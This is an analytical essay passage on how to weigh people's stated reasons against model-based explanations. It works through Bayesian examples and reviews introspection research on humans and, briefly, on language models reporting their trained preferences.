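Colin can't join his running club for the first time again, so nobody can test whether he would have joined if his boss hadn't been a member. An observer who hears one reason from Colin and works out another from his goals can calculate which is more likely to be right if she knows roughly how often each method finds the operative reason. The accuracies in this calculation are illustrative and are meant to show how the answer depends on them.

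Suppose joining would serve four of Colin's goals: losing weight, winning a promotion, making friends and sleeping better. He joined for exactly one of these, and the observer starts out thinking each is equally likely. Colin says he joined to lose weight. A rational-choice model points to the promotion, because that is the only goal he cares about enough to get up at six on a Sunday.

Let k be the number of candidate reasons, s the report accuracy and m the model accuracy. Assume that the report and the model err independently, and that when either is wrong, it is equally likely to give any of the k − 1 wrong reasons.

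If Colin is right, he named the operative reason, which has probability s, and the model gave one particular wrong reason, which has probability (1 − m)/(k − 1). The product of these is the weight for Colin's report being right. Swapping s and m gives the weight for the model being right. If both are wrong, the operative reason is one of the k − 2 that neither gave, so the weight is (k − 2) × (1 − s)/(k − 1) × (1 − m)/(k − 1). Dividing each weight by the sum of all three gives the probabilities.

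| When they disagree | Weight | s = 0.6, m = 0.7 | s = 0.6, m = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The report is right | s(1 − m)/(k − 1) | 33% | 53% |
| The model is right | m(1 − s)/(k − 1) | 52% | 24% |
| Neither is right | (k − 2)(1 − s)(1 − m)/(k − 1)² | 15% | 24% |

The percentages are rounded and assume four candidates. In the first case, reports like Colin's are right 60% of the time, but this one has only a one in three chance of being right because the model, which is slightly more reliable, contradicts it. In the second case, the model is less reliable than the report, and Colin is more likely than not to be right.

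When the report and the model disagree, the report gets more weight if s(1 − m) > m(1 − s), which simplifies to s > m, where s is the report's accuracy and m is the model's. The model gets more weight if m > s. The number of candidate reasons doesn't change which source is more likely to be right, but it does change how likely that source is to be right. With a report accuracy of 0.3, a model accuracy of 0.2 and ten candidates, the report is right in 27% of disagreements, the model is right in 16%, and both are wrong in the other 57%.

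*Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) uses the same mathematics to decide which of several contradictory databases to believe, and its version is quicker to calculate. Each source multiplies the weight of the reason it names by (k − 1) × accuracy / (1 − accuracy), where k is the number of possible reasons. For Colin's report that is 3 × 0.6/0.4 = 4.5, and for the model it is 3 × 0.7/0.3 = 7. The two reasons nobody named have a weight of 1 each, so Colin's chance of being right is 4.5/(4.5 + 7 + 1 + 1), or one in three, as before.

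This makes it easy to add another source. Suppose Colin's sister also thinks he joined to lose weight, and she is right about his reasons half the time, which gives her opinion a factor of 3. His stated reason now counts 4.5 × 3 = 13.5 against the model's 7, and its probability rises to 60%. But if she thinks so only because Colin told her, her opinion adds no evidence.

### When they agree

Now suppose Colin says he joined to get promoted, as the model predicts. Either both sources are right, which has probability sm, or both give the same wrong reason, which has probability (1 − s)(1 − m)/(k − 1). If s is 0.6 and m is 0.7, these probabilities are 0.42 and 0.04, so the shared answer is right 91% of the time. It is more reliable than either source alone because independent mistakes don't often coincide.

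Colin's stated reason and the model's explanation agree much more often if he inferred his reason from what he did, as Cushman thinks people often do. If he merely gives the reason the model would produce, that reason is right only 70% of the time, the same as the model's accuracy without him.

Philosophers have debated a similar question about witnesses. Roche's *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* describes a case with ten equally likely suspects, in which several witnesses who haven't conferred all name Smith. C. I. Lewis thought their agreement would be no evidence against Smith unless each witness had some credibility alone. Laurence BonJour thought that enough agreement would be convincing even from habitual liars. Roche grants that later work in probability theory proved Lewis right, provided that "no credibility" means that one witness's word leaves the chance of Smith's guilt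 at one in ten. In that case, the chance would stay at one in ten even if twenty such witnesses named him.

A witness who is as likely to lie as to tell the truth is much more useful than a random guess, which would be right only one time in ten. By the formula for agreement, if two such witnesses independently name Smith, the probability that he is guilty is 90%. Likewise, with four candidates, Colin's report is evidence for what he says as long as it is right more than a quarter of the time. If a report that is right only 40% of the time independently agreed with the model, it would raise the model's probability from 70% to 82%.

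Now suppose half the reports copy the model and the other half are independent, with an accuracy of 0.6. If the report and the model agree, the observer can't tell which kind of report she has heard, and the shared answer is right 77% of the time. If they disagree, the report can't be a copy, so only the accuracy of independent reports matters, and the probabilities are again 33%, 52% and 15%.

So an agent's overall record can be a poor guide to how far to trust her when she contradicts the model. Suppose the model is right 40% of the time, half of all reports copy it, and the rest are right 60% of the time. Reports as a whole are then right only half the time, because the copied ones repeat the model's mistakes, and people seem worse at knowing their reasons than they are. An observer who used that overall figure would give a dissenting report a 43% chance of being right, when it should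 be 53%.

Researchers could look for copying between people's stated reasons and the model by checking the mistakes they share. Dong and colleagues give the example of five databases that list where five computer scientists work. Two of them copied from a third, adding some errors of their own, and a majority vote gets three of the scientists wrong. Shared errors are stronger evidence of copying than shared correct entries, because accurate sources agree anyway. If experiments had established the real reasons for many acts, researchers could look at the cases where the stated reason and the model's answer were both wrong. With four candidate reasons and independent errors, the two should match in about a third of those cases. If they matched nearly every time, people would probably be consulting the model, or something very like it, to explain themselves.

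Copying can also go the other way, from the stated reason to the model. Suppose the observer's only evidence that Colin's boss promotes people he runs with is Colin's own explanation of why he joined. The model then relies on Colin's report, so its agreement with him isn't independent support for that report.

### Predicting the act and finding the reason

Model accuracy is not the same as how often a model predicts what people do, which researchers can measure much more easily.

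O'Mahoney gives the example of a leader who signs a cease-fire. The leader may want a lasting peace, or may want time to rest and redeploy troops before attacking again. Suppose a leader with either aim would sign 95% of the time. A model that assumes either aim would then predict the signature with 95% probability. But because the signature is equally likely under both aims, by Bayes' rule it doesn't change the odds between them. If the two aims were equally likely beforehand, someone who picks one because the model predicted the signature has a 50% chance of being right.

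Colin's case would be similar if he cared equally about all four of his goals. Each goal would be a reason to join, so the model could only pick one at random, with an accuracy of 0.25. Its factor would be 3 × 0.25/0.75 = 1, the same as for a reason nobody had named. Colin's report would then be right 60% of the time whether or not it matched the model's pick. His report may be the only evidence that separates the four goals, so it could be useful even if it were not very accurate.

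The leader's statement is less helpful, because she would want to say "peace" whatever her aim. If she always says it when it is true and says it 95% of the time when it is false, hearing it raises the probability of a peaceful aim from 50% to 51%. The observer would learn more from an action she would take with only one of the aims, such as moving fresh troops to the front during the truce.

A model can also explain what people did but not why they did it, even when there is plenty of evidence about both. Political scientists have used the idea of audience costs to explain several puzzles about international crises. A leader who publicly threatens another country will lose support at home if she backs down, so a public threat should be more believable. The theory made sense of what leaders did, but apparently it didn't capture their reasons. According to O'Mahoney, the historian Marc Trachtenberg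 asked whether governments actually make this calculation and found that it didn't motivate leaders in the crises he studied. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard found hardly any evidence of it in crises since 1945.

Failed predictions also lower the share of acts that a model explains correctly. If a model correctly predicts 80% of people's acts and gives the right reason for half of those, it explains only 40% of all acts correctly. But an observer who already knows that Colin joined, as the model predicted, should use 50% as the model's accuracy in Colin's case. If the model had predicted that he would stay in bed, it would offer no reason for his joining to weigh against the one he stated.

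### Where the assumptions fail

The calculation assumes that one reason operated alone. If parking rises only to £4, it takes both the charge and the health benefit to make the commuter give up her car. O'Mahoney suggests treating such a set of reasons as a single complex reason. That works, but the number of possible reasons grows quickly. Colin's four goals produce 15, counting each goal alone and every combination. An observer would also have to decide whether "to lose weight" counts as correct when the full reason is "to lose weight and make friends".

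People may also disagree about how likely each reason was to begin with. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis in Qualitative Case Research*, work through a case from Chile in 2005. During an election campaign, President Lagos challenged the right-wing opposition to abolish a tax break for shareholders who belonged to the richest 0.5% of the population. The opposition controlled the senate and had protected the tax break in the past, but it voted to end it. Fairfield and Charman compare four explanations:

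- Lagos's appeal to fairness made the opposition afraid of losing votes.
- Chile's stable institutions encouraged parties to cooperate.
- Electoral competition drove the parties towards policies that benefit the median voter, as a standard rational-choice model of politics predicts.
- The opposition's wealthy supporters had less to lose than before, because fewer shares now qualified.

One piece of evidence is a stated reason from a right-wing party's deputy, who told an interviewer that his side had reluctantly accepted the reform "so as not to harm the presidential option". How far this should persuade someone depends partly on how likely they thought each explanation was beforehand. Fairfield and Charman try three sets of starting probabilities. One treats the explanations as equally likely, one nearly rules out the median-voter model because of earlier research, and one belongs to an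 imaginary sceptic who thinks each rival explanation is about 100,000 times more likely than the first explanation.

They count a piece of evidence as strong if it is 1,000 times as likely under one explanation as under another. Two independent pieces that strong would persuade the sceptic, making the first explanation ten times as likely as each of its rivals. A stated reason is rarely that strong. With four candidates and evenly spread errors, it would have to be right 99.7% of the time to qualify. A report as good as Colin's changes the odds by a factor of only 4.5, so the sceptic would need eight independent reports like it before she preferred the first explanation to any one rival.

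Fairfield and Charman also assume that only one of the four explanations is true, which they acknowledge may be too simple. For example, fear of losing votes may have been enough to move the opposition only because its supporters no longer cared much about the tax break.

The assumption that errors spread evenly is probably the least realistic, because people who give a false reason tend to choose one that sounds good. Suppose Colin still gives his real reason 60% of the time, but when he joins for some other reason and gives a false one, he says "to lose weight" in 80% of cases, because it sounds better than wanting a promotion. The model still points to the promotion and is right 70% of the time. The chance that he joined to lose weight then falls from 33% to 17%, and the chance that he joined for the promotion rises to 64%.

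The rule of trusting the more accurate source also fails. Colin's reports are right 60% of the time, but even if the model were right only 40% of the time, its answer here would be very slightly more probable than his. Much of his accuracy comes from occasions when he gives a less flattering answer, and here he gave the more flattering one. He would deserve more trust if he said he had joined to impress his boss. The Chilean deputy's statement may deserve some extra trust because he could have given a more flattering reason, that his party had come to care about inequality.

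### Advice on politicians' motives

O'Mahoney recommends explaining a political actor's behavior by the reason that fits the most independent kinds of evidence, a principle he calls consilience. He distinguishes evidence from statements, actions and the strategic context. He thinks the context alone is "only weak evidence", because the same situation can give someone several reasons for the same act. For example, Beth Simmons and Allison Danner argued that governments fighting civil wars joined the International Criminal Court to make their promises of peace more believable. O'Mahoney replies that such a government might equally have wanted outside support in the war, or a bargaining chip in trade talks.

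The calculation mostly supports him. A model built from someone's goals and context will have low accuracy when the same act would serve several goals, and a statement that agrees with the model can greatly raise the probability that its explanation is right. But this depends on the statement being independent of the context, and politicians know their own context very well. A minister who can see which reason would make sense of her decision can offer that reason to a journalist, or sincerely come to believe it.

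The same caution applies when someone's statements agree with each other. O'Mahoney cites a study in which Jonathan Renshon compared President Kennedy's public speeches with secret recordings of his meetings and found strikingly similar political beliefs in both. This is good evidence that Kennedy wasn't saying one thing in public and another in private, but much weaker evidence that he knew why he acted, because if he was mistaken about his reasons, he would repeat the mistake in both places.

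O'Mahoney also thinks we should take people's stated reasons at face value unless we have a concrete reason to doubt them. This is sensible advice about lying, if lies usually create some inconsistency. It works less well for honest mistakes, which O'Mahoney acknowledges people can make about their own reasons. If sincere reports of some kind are right only 40% of the time, we have enough reason to doubt any given report of that kind, even if nothing about the speaker looks suspicious.

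When there is concrete evidence of lying, it matters most how likely the speaker was to make each statement under each explanation. In the sixteenth century, the Holy Roman Emperor Charles V justified his war on two Protestant states by saying that they had broken the peace. He wrote to his sister that this was a pretext for a war about religion, and that the pretext would divide his enemies for a while. We'd expect both statements if religion was his reason, since the letter gives his motive for the public one, but the letter is very hard to explain if he was punishing a breach of the peace.

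It also helps to compare what people said before and after their incentives changed. In the 1960s, a letter on behalf of American manufacturers gave reasons for supporting a different version of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme for the elderly, and one researcher concluded that business wanted some version of it. David Broockman found that business groups had firmly opposed the scheme in earlier statements, including some made before the Democrats' landslide in the 1964 election. Once the scheme looked likely to pass, they had a motive to propose a weaker one even if they wanted none, so the letter was poor evidence of what they wanted.

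Actions should be weighed in the same way. To test whether the Bush administration really invaded Iraq because it feared Saddam Hussein's chemical and biological weapons, Jon Elster suggested checking whether it took steps to protect its own troops from them. Failing to do so would suggest insincerity. In discussing this test, O'Mahoney points out that a sincere administration might also have neglected such steps if it planned badly in general. Suppose an insincere administration would have left the troops unprotected 90% of the time, and a sincere but disorganised one 50% of the time. Finding them unprotected would then multiply the odds of insincerity by only 1.8, so we would learn less from it than from a report as good as Colin's.

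## Whether agents know more about their choices than an informed observer

The example stipulated that Colin's reports were right 60% of the time. Researchers usually can't measure how accurate real reports are, because they don't know people's operative reasons. They can more easily find out whether an agent explains her choices better than an informed observer does. An informed observer sees the same options and choices as the agent but has no access to her mind. If the commuter's friend is as good as she is at working out why she cycled, he seems to gain nothing by asking her.

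Equal accuracy isn't quite enough to show that an agent's answer adds nothing to her friend's, because hers can still support his if their mistakes are independent. Her answer adds nothing only if they give the same answers, including the same wrong ones. If she is reliably more accurate than a friend who has seen everything she did, the result is easier to interpret, because she must know something that he doesn't.

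### An early test

Nisbett and Bellows ran an early version of this comparison in 1977. Students read the file of a young woman called Jill, who had applied for a job at a crisis centre. The researchers varied five details of the file from student to student, including Jill's looks, her academic record and whether she had spilled coffee at her interview. Each student rated Jill on qualities such as intelligence and likeability, then said how much each detail had influenced the ratings. Other students, who hadn't read the file, said how much they would expect such details to influence their own ratings.

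The two groups gave very similar answers. Except for the ratings of intelligence, neither group's answers matched the effects the researchers found by comparing the files. This is what we'd expect if people explain their judgments with a shared theory of what influences people, as Nisbett and Wilson thought.

The study's main weakness is that it compared what individuals said with the average effect on the group. Suppose the spilled coffee made half the students like Jill more, because it made her seem human, and made the other half like her less by the same amount. The average effect would have been zero, so all the students who correctly said the coffee had influenced them would have counted as wrong.

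Adair and Spinner's *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* also argues that similar explanations from participants and observers are not evidence that participants lack access to their own minds. If you take an umbrella on a wet day, you and a stranger will both say you took it because of the rain. The stranger has to infer this, but you may simply know it.

Smith and Miller argued that several of Nisbett's studies had used the wrong statistical tests. When they reanalysed the data from his study with Bellows, they found clear evidence that the students had access to their own mental processes. They recommended that researchers stop asking whether people have such access and find out when they have it.

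### A hundred choices each

In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem with averages by having each participant make a hundred choices, enough to estimate what influenced that person's decisions.

In the first two studies, participants chose between imaginary homes to rent. For each choice, they saw a table comparing two homes on nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic, and had to wait seven seconds before picking one. Everyone in the first study saw the same pairs of homes, while each participant in the second saw a different set. In a third study, participants chose between real films described by viewers' ratings of attributes such as plot and dialogue. These choices had a small consequence, because each participant had to watch the trailer of a film she had chosen. The researchers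 recruited 300 Americans for each study and analysed the answers of about 240.

Participants knew from the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that anyone would ask them about it. Afterwards they rated how much they had cared about each attribute, from not at all to so much that it completely determined their choices. They also read descriptions of three heuristics and said how well each described what they had done.

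To check these reports, the researchers needed an account of how a person turns nine attributes into a choice. In the method that Morris and colleagues call "classically rational", she gives each attribute a weight, which is how much it counts in her choices, and scores each home on each attribute. The value of a home is then

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉,

where each w is a weight and each x is the home's score on that attribute. She picks the home with the higher value.

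The heuristics simplify this calculation. Suppose that Nadia gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen a weight of 0.20, and ignores everything else. Home A scores 0.5 for size and 0.1 for its kitchen, and home B scores 0.3 and 0.9. Her choice depends on which method she uses:

| Method | Home A | Home B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weigh everything | 0.395 | 0.405 | B |
| Look only at the most important attribute | 0.5 | 0.3 | A |
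| Count every attribute she cares about equally | 0.6 | 1.2 | B |
| Note only which home is better on each attribute, then apply the weights | 0.75 | 0.20 | A |

Some of the heuristics can be combined, which gives six possible methods. For each participant, the researchers found the weights and the method that best fitted her hundred choices, and compared them with what she had said. They measured the match between reported and fitted weights by their correlation, which is 1 if the two sets line up perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated.

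| | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, different pairs for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, leaving out people who used a single attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Share who reported their whole method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

The second row leaves out participants who had chosen by a single attribute, around half of those in the studies of homes. They only had to name that attribute to get a perfect correlation. The correlations fall only slightly without them, so their easy task doesn't explain the result. People also didn't do well merely by knowing which attributes they had ignored. For each person's three most important attributes alone, the average correlations were still 0.71 and 0.80 for homes, though only 0.42 for films.

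People were less accurate about their method. They were right two or three times as often as someone guessing at random among six methods, who would be right about 17% of the time, but most still got some part of it wrong.

The researchers recruited observers for the first study of homes and for the study of films. Each observer saw all of one participant's choices and tried to report that person's weights and method. The observers' average correlation was about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, which was 0.17 and 0.25 lower than the participants'. The participants were also 24% to 35% more likely than the observers to report the whole method correctly, but this advantage is less certain because both differences only just reached statistical significance. Lack of effort is unlikely to explain why the observers did worse, because only the observers earned a bonus for accuracy.

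So participants knew something about their choices that a motivated stranger couldn't learn by studying them. Many specialists wouldn't have expected them to know so much. Morris and colleagues described the studies of homes to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the results. On average they predicted a correlation of 0.44, and only three predicted one as high as 0.80. Senior faculty gave the lowest forecasts, averaging 0.32. But the experts accurately predicted how many people would know their own method. Their average forecast was that 36% would report it correctly, which was almost exactly the result.

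### If the observer also knew the goals

These observers had a harder task than someone who already knows the agent's goals, because they had to work out how much each person cared about size, kitchens and traffic. If we know this from the start, as we do with the commuter, much of what the participants reported so accurately is not new to us.

But knowing what someone cares about doesn't tell us what she based her choice on. Suppose Nadia cares about kitchens, at the weight given above, but finds the tables tiring and just picks the larger home each time. An observer who knows her goals will predict that she chooses home B. When she chooses A, he has to treat it as a mistake. If she says "I just went for the bigger one", she gives him the explanation he lacked.

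Her report can also correct the model when it predicts her choice correctly. If the larger home also has the better kitchen, the model predicts that she will choose it, partly because of the kitchen. Yet she would have chosen the same home even with a terrible kitchen, so by the counterfactual test its size was her only reason. Since about half the people choosing homes used one attribute, there may have been many cases like this. We can't tell how many, because the researchers didn't separately measure what participants wanted from a home, and some of those who chose by size may not have cared about anything else.

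The classically rational method was the best fit for only 40% of participants across the studies, which counts against the assumption that people weigh everything they care about. It counts less against using the rational-choice model to identify people's reasons, because the model can be wrong about how someone chose and still pick out the right attribute. If Nadia looks only at size, and size also decides the full calculation, the model correctly identifies size as her reason.

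The 40% figure also makes the participants' knowledge of their own methods look less impressive. An outsider who assumed everyone was classically rational would have been right about roughly 40% of them without seeing any of their choices. Participants were right about themselves 39% of the time, averaged over the three studies.

The reports were still of some use. People who had used a given heuristic were about twice as likely to say so as people who hadn't, while an outsider who says the same thing about everybody can't pick out those who used it. By the reasoning in Colin's case, such reports can improve on the default assumption even if they are no more accurate overall.

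### How far the result reaches

The participants chose homes from tables that named all nine attributes and gave them equal prominence. Few people choose a home that way. Someone visiting a flat may like it for its afternoon light without ever thinking about the light, so she can't report it as a reason. Morris and colleagues accept that people may be less aware of attributes that aren't spelled out. The films may already show a little of this. Viewers' ratings of plot and dialogue probably rise and fall together, which would make it harder for anyone, including the researchers, to tell which of the two had mattered.

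Several other features of the studies probably helped. The participants had been told to watch how they chose, and they reported on it shortly afterwards, so the task was more like thinking aloud than explaining a decision from last year. They also described a policy they had followed a hundred times, whereas the commuter has to explain her choice on one particular morning. Nadia might know that she usually chooses flats by size and still be wrong about why she took the small one with the balcony.

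The participants also had little reason to be embarrassed about admitting, for example, that they ignored the kitchen when choosing a home. Morris and colleagues point out that people choosing between other people may be motivated not to know about their own biases, or may know about them and not report them. An employer choosing between job applicants is in that position.

Another worry is that the participants may have had more evidence than the observers without special access to their own minds. Nadia can remember how much she hated her last cramped flat, and infer that size must have mattered to her. An observer who saw only her hundred choices couldn't. The researchers think this is unlikely to be the full explanation. People with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate about their choices, although they had more memories to draw on. Observers of a similar age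 and background to the person they were judging did no better than other observers.

These checks don't settle the matter, as Morris and colleagues acknowledge. One could test it by using a subtle visual cue to change people's choices in a way they wouldn't predict, and seeing whether they can report the change, since memories of old flats wouldn't help them do so.

For someone deciding whether to believe a stated reason, why the agent is more accurate than an observer may not matter much. If Nadia is more accurate because she remembers her last flat, she is still more accurate. The source of her accuracy matters when we want to know how far the result generalizes. When a person faces a new kind of choice, she should do badly if she relies on memories of similar choices, but not if she can observe her own thinking.

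The hardest problem is that the benchmark is itself a model. A participant's "true" weights are the ones that best reproduce her choices, assuming that she used the same weights and method throughout and that one attribute never changed the importance of another. If she cares about traffic only when a home has no garden, no set of fixed weights describes her correctly. The researchers tested the procedure on simulated choosers whose weights they knew, and it recovered those weights, which shows that it works on choosers who fit the assumptions.

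Morris and colleagues argue that errors in the model add noise, so the figures probably understate how well people know their weights. That seems right for most kinds of error. But when a participant's report and the fitted model disagree, we can't always tell which is wrong. Because the study counts every such disagreement as the participant's error, we can't use it to estimate how often a model is more accurate than the agent.

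Participants also varied widely in accuracy, from describing their choices almost perfectly to doing worse than chance. None of the many measures the researchers tried reliably predicted who would do well, including tests of attention and reasoning and questionnaires about how well people thought they understood themselves. People who feel that they know their own minds apparently know them no better than others do. An observer therefore shouldn't trust a report more because the speaker seems insightful, just as a confident explanation of a switched photograph didn't show that the speaker had chosen it.

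### Following someone else's rule

Researchers can check a report without fitting a model by having someone else use it to reproduce the agent's choices. Arrieta and Nielsen (2024), in *Procedural Decision-Making In The Face Of Complexity*, asked people to make 25 choices between pairs of lotteries. At some point, without warning, they asked each chooser to write a message explaining how she had made her last five choices. Another participant then read the message, looked at the same five pairs and guessed what she had picked. Both could earn $5 for a correct guess.

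The chooser couldn't look back at the lotteries while writing, and she knew that the guesser would see them in a different order, so writing "I took the first one, then the second" would not have helped. She had to describe something like a rule, such as always taking the lottery whose worst outcome was better. Arrieta and Nielsen deliberately asked people how they chose, not why, but we can also learn from such a rule what mattered in the choice.

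Other participants guessed without seeing the message. The researchers focused on the pairs where choosers disagreed most, because a lottery that nearly everyone prefers is easy to guess anyway.

| Possible outcomes in each lottery | Correct guesses without the message | Gain from reading it |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 54% | 2.5 percentage points |
| Three | 56% | 4.6 percentage points |
| Ten | 53% | 12.0 percentage points |

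Without the message, people were right little more than half the time. The message hardly helped when the lotteries were simple, but it raised accuracy to about 65% when they had ten possible outcomes.

Arrieta and Nielsen think that complicated choices were easier to explain because people facing them stop relying on their instincts and adopt a simple rule, which they can then put into words. Those who chose between ten-outcome lotteries were also more likely to say that they had developed a rule. The researchers also allow that people may always follow rules and just switch to simpler ones when a choice gets complicated.

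In a second experiment, people were to choose a charity from a menu of either two or six, according to the plan in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record the designs of their experiments. As with the lotteries, the messages helped more when the choice was more complex.

If this is right, the difficulty of a choice may help us judge whether to believe the explanation for it. Someone who has compared six mortgages can probably say that she chose the lowest monthly payment, but someone who preferred one of two paintings may be unable to explain her choice accurately, even if she found it easy. People also didn't always adopt the rules a textbook would suggest. Choosing the lottery with the higher average payoff is about the simplest rule there is, and the choosers could press a button to see those averages, but that rule doesn't seem to explain why the messages helped more with complex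 lotteries.

This test has an advantage over the one with homes and films because it compares the guesses with people's actual choices rather than with a model of them. But it gave the guessers much less information, and those who saw no message hadn't seen any of the chooser's other decisions. An observer who had watched her choose twenty times might have spotted her rule without help. The experiment shows that people's descriptions contain information about their choices, but it doesn't show that the descriptions were the only possible source of that information.

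Even with ten outcomes, about a third of the guesses were wrong. Perhaps those choosers described their rules badly or strayed from them, or perhaps the readers misapplied the rules. Arrieta and Nielsen (2025), in *Procedural Decision-Making in Response to Complexity*, plan to investigate part of this by giving the descriptions to new participants and measuring how consistently those participants follow them. The trial is due to end in December 2026.

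### Preferences chosen by the researchers

Researchers can train language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, to choose according to random preferences and then check whether the models can report those preferences, which nobody can do with a person. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained two of OpenAI's models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, on the choices of a hundred characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a flat. Each character gave random weights to five attributes, and these weights never appeared in the training examples.

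The models learned to choose as the characters did. When the researchers asked for the weights in a separate conversation, the models' answers correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights that fitted their choices. The correlations were close to zero for versions without the training, so common sense about flats doesn't explain the result. Practice at accurately reporting some characters' weights raised the correlations for other characters to about 0.75.

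This early result comes from two models released in 2024. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) repeated the experiment with the Qwen3 family of models and found that accurate reports were much harder to produce than accurate choices. Only the largest model came to report its new preferences well, and only late in training. Earlier, its choices followed the intended weights closely, with a correlation of 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. The second correlation later rose to 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. In models that reported accurately, choosing and reporting relied more on the same internal components.

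Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, are more sceptical. They re-examined other experiments that seemed to show models detecting their own internal states, and found that simpler explanations could account for the results. They accept that Plunkett and colleagues controlled well for guessing, but note that the models may be reporting stored facts about themselves rather than monitoring a decision as it happens. The commuter may also be reporting a stored fact about herself when she cites her health.

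### People who know us well

The observers of Nadia's choices would be strangers to her, but the commuter's friend has known the commuter for years. People sometimes say that our friends know us better than we know ourselves, and the psychologist Simine Vazire has tested this claim for personality traits.

In *Who Knows What About a Person?*, Vazire (2010) proposed that people should be better judges than others of their own traits when these are hard to see from outside, such as a tendency to worry, while others should be better judges of traits that people care a lot about having, such as intelligence. She explained in the National Humanities Center's *Bright Spots and Blind Spots in Self-Knowledge* (2010) that we have so much at stake in judging ourselves that our motives distort our judgment, though not always in a flattering direction.

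In an article for the Association for Psychological Science, Vazire reported that friends and family often rated people's intelligence and looks higher than those people rated themselves. But the ratings from friends and family were more realistic, because they were highest for people who really were smarter or better-looking, while people's own ratings had almost no relationship to the facts. She still advised trusting what people say about their own mental and emotional lives.

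Vazire has since lost confidence in the 2010 paper. In a statement in *Putting the Self in Self-Correction*, she wrote that she had run many more analyses than she reported, picked the ones that made the contrast look most striking, and come up with her explanation after seeing the results. The paper is therefore weak evidence for the pattern it describes.

Later research on abilities gives the pattern some support. *Believing in one's abilities* summarises a series of studies in which other people often judged a person's verbal intelligence better than the person did. People were usually the better judges of how well they understood their own feelings and got on with others. For some abilities, neither people's own judgements nor those of others were very accurate.

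Vazire's project report, published on Grantome, concludes that people know themselves about as well as others know them, but no better. Even taken at face value, then, her work doesn't show that others generally know us better. The report draws partly on *Knowing Me, Knowing You*, in which Vazire and Mehl compared how accurately people rate their own daily behavior with how accurately those who know them rate it.

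A trait is also very different from a reason. Friends are well placed to judge whether someone is talkative, because they can watch her on many occasions and compare her with other people. A reason belongs to a single act, so a friend could watch the commuter cycle every day for a month without learning why she set out that first morning.

Vazire's two conditions also favour different sides here. Reasons are hard to see from outside, which favours the agent, but some are much more creditable than others, which favours the observer. The commuter may be the only person who could have noticed what moved her, but she may also have the strongest motive to get it wrong.

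The friend can still use what he knows about her character, as long as he treats it as background evidence. Suppose he knows that she hates wasting money, and so thinks the charge is three times as likely as her health to have been her reason. She tells him it was her health. If these are the only two candidates and reports like hers are right 60% of the time, her answer multiplies the odds in favour of health by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. He should then think the charge is only twice as likely as her health.

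## How well actions can be predicted from known goals

The commuter's friend thinks the parking charge is the more likely reason, but he should trust his calculation only to the extent that his model is reliable. He can check how often the model predicts what the commuter does, but a correct prediction doesn't show why she did it, and he can't easily check how often the model identifies her reasons.

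### Goals and ways of choosing

Economists and computer scientists often try to infer what people want from what they do. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) showed that behaviour alone isn't enough to do this. The paper describes a person by her goals and her "planner", which is whatever turns those goals into actions, including her biases, forgetfulness and false beliefs.

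Suppose an observer has watched a man called Peter for so long that he can predict everything Peter will do. Peter eats a bar of chocolate every evening. The sensible explanation is that he likes chocolate, would also like to lose weight, and gives in to temptation. But the evidence fits at least three other explanations equally well:

- Peter wants to do exactly what he does at every moment, and always succeeds.
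- Peter wants to avoid everything he does, and always fails.
- Peter wants nothing, and would do the same things whatever he wanted.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that these explanations, though they sound far-fetched, are among the simplest available if simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the goals and the planner. The sensible explanation takes longer to state because it has to specify how strong the temptation is and when Peter gives in to it. The opposite explanation, in which Peter has the reverse goals and a planner that works against them, is about as simple as the sensible one.

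People constantly judge what others want, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that we share some assumptions about what people want and what counts as sensible, and that we can't have learned these assumptions from observation alone.

If we know Peter's goals, we can reject any explanation that gives him different ones. But we still don't know his planner, the process that turns his goals into actions. His behaviour shows which actions it produces from the goals he has, but to find the reason he actually acted on, we would also like to know which actions it would produce from other goals.

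For example, a commuter who compares her options and one who copies her neighbour may have the same goals, including staying healthy, and both cycle to work. If they stopped caring about their health, the first might take the shuttle, but the second would keep cycling. An observer can't change their goals, but he could watch what they do when the neighbour is on holiday. If he has seen them on only one morning, he has to ask them why they cycle.

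### Allowing for mistakes

A model that always predicts the best option will be wrong whenever someone chooses another. Researchers often deal with this by using a noisy-choice rule, under which people are more likely to choose better options but don't always choose the best one. The probability of choosing option i is

P(i) = exp(b × Vᵢ) / [exp(b × V₁) + exp(b × V₂) + …],

where V is the value of an option and b is a number that researchers usually estimate from people's choices. With parking at £9, cycling is worth £6 more to the commuter than driving, and the shuttle is worth £4 more. The rule gives these probabilities, which are rounded:

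| | Cycling (£6) | Shuttle (£4) | Driving (£0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| b = 0.1 | 42% | 35% | 23% |
| b = 0.5 | 71% | 26% | 4% |
| b = 2 | 98% | 2% | 0% |

The parameter b measures how closely her choices follow the values in the model. When b is 0.5, a £2 advantage makes cycling 2.7 times as likely as the shuttle, but when b is 0.1, it makes cycling only 1.2 times as likely.

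The parameter b doesn't explain why her choices depart from those values. Suppose she cycles on 71% of days and usually takes the shuttle on the others. She may be absent-minded, or she may cycle whenever it is dry. If she is responding to the weather, her choices aren't noisy, and an observer who knew the weather could predict most of them. The same figure could also describe a hundred commuters who never vary what they do, 71 of whom cycle.

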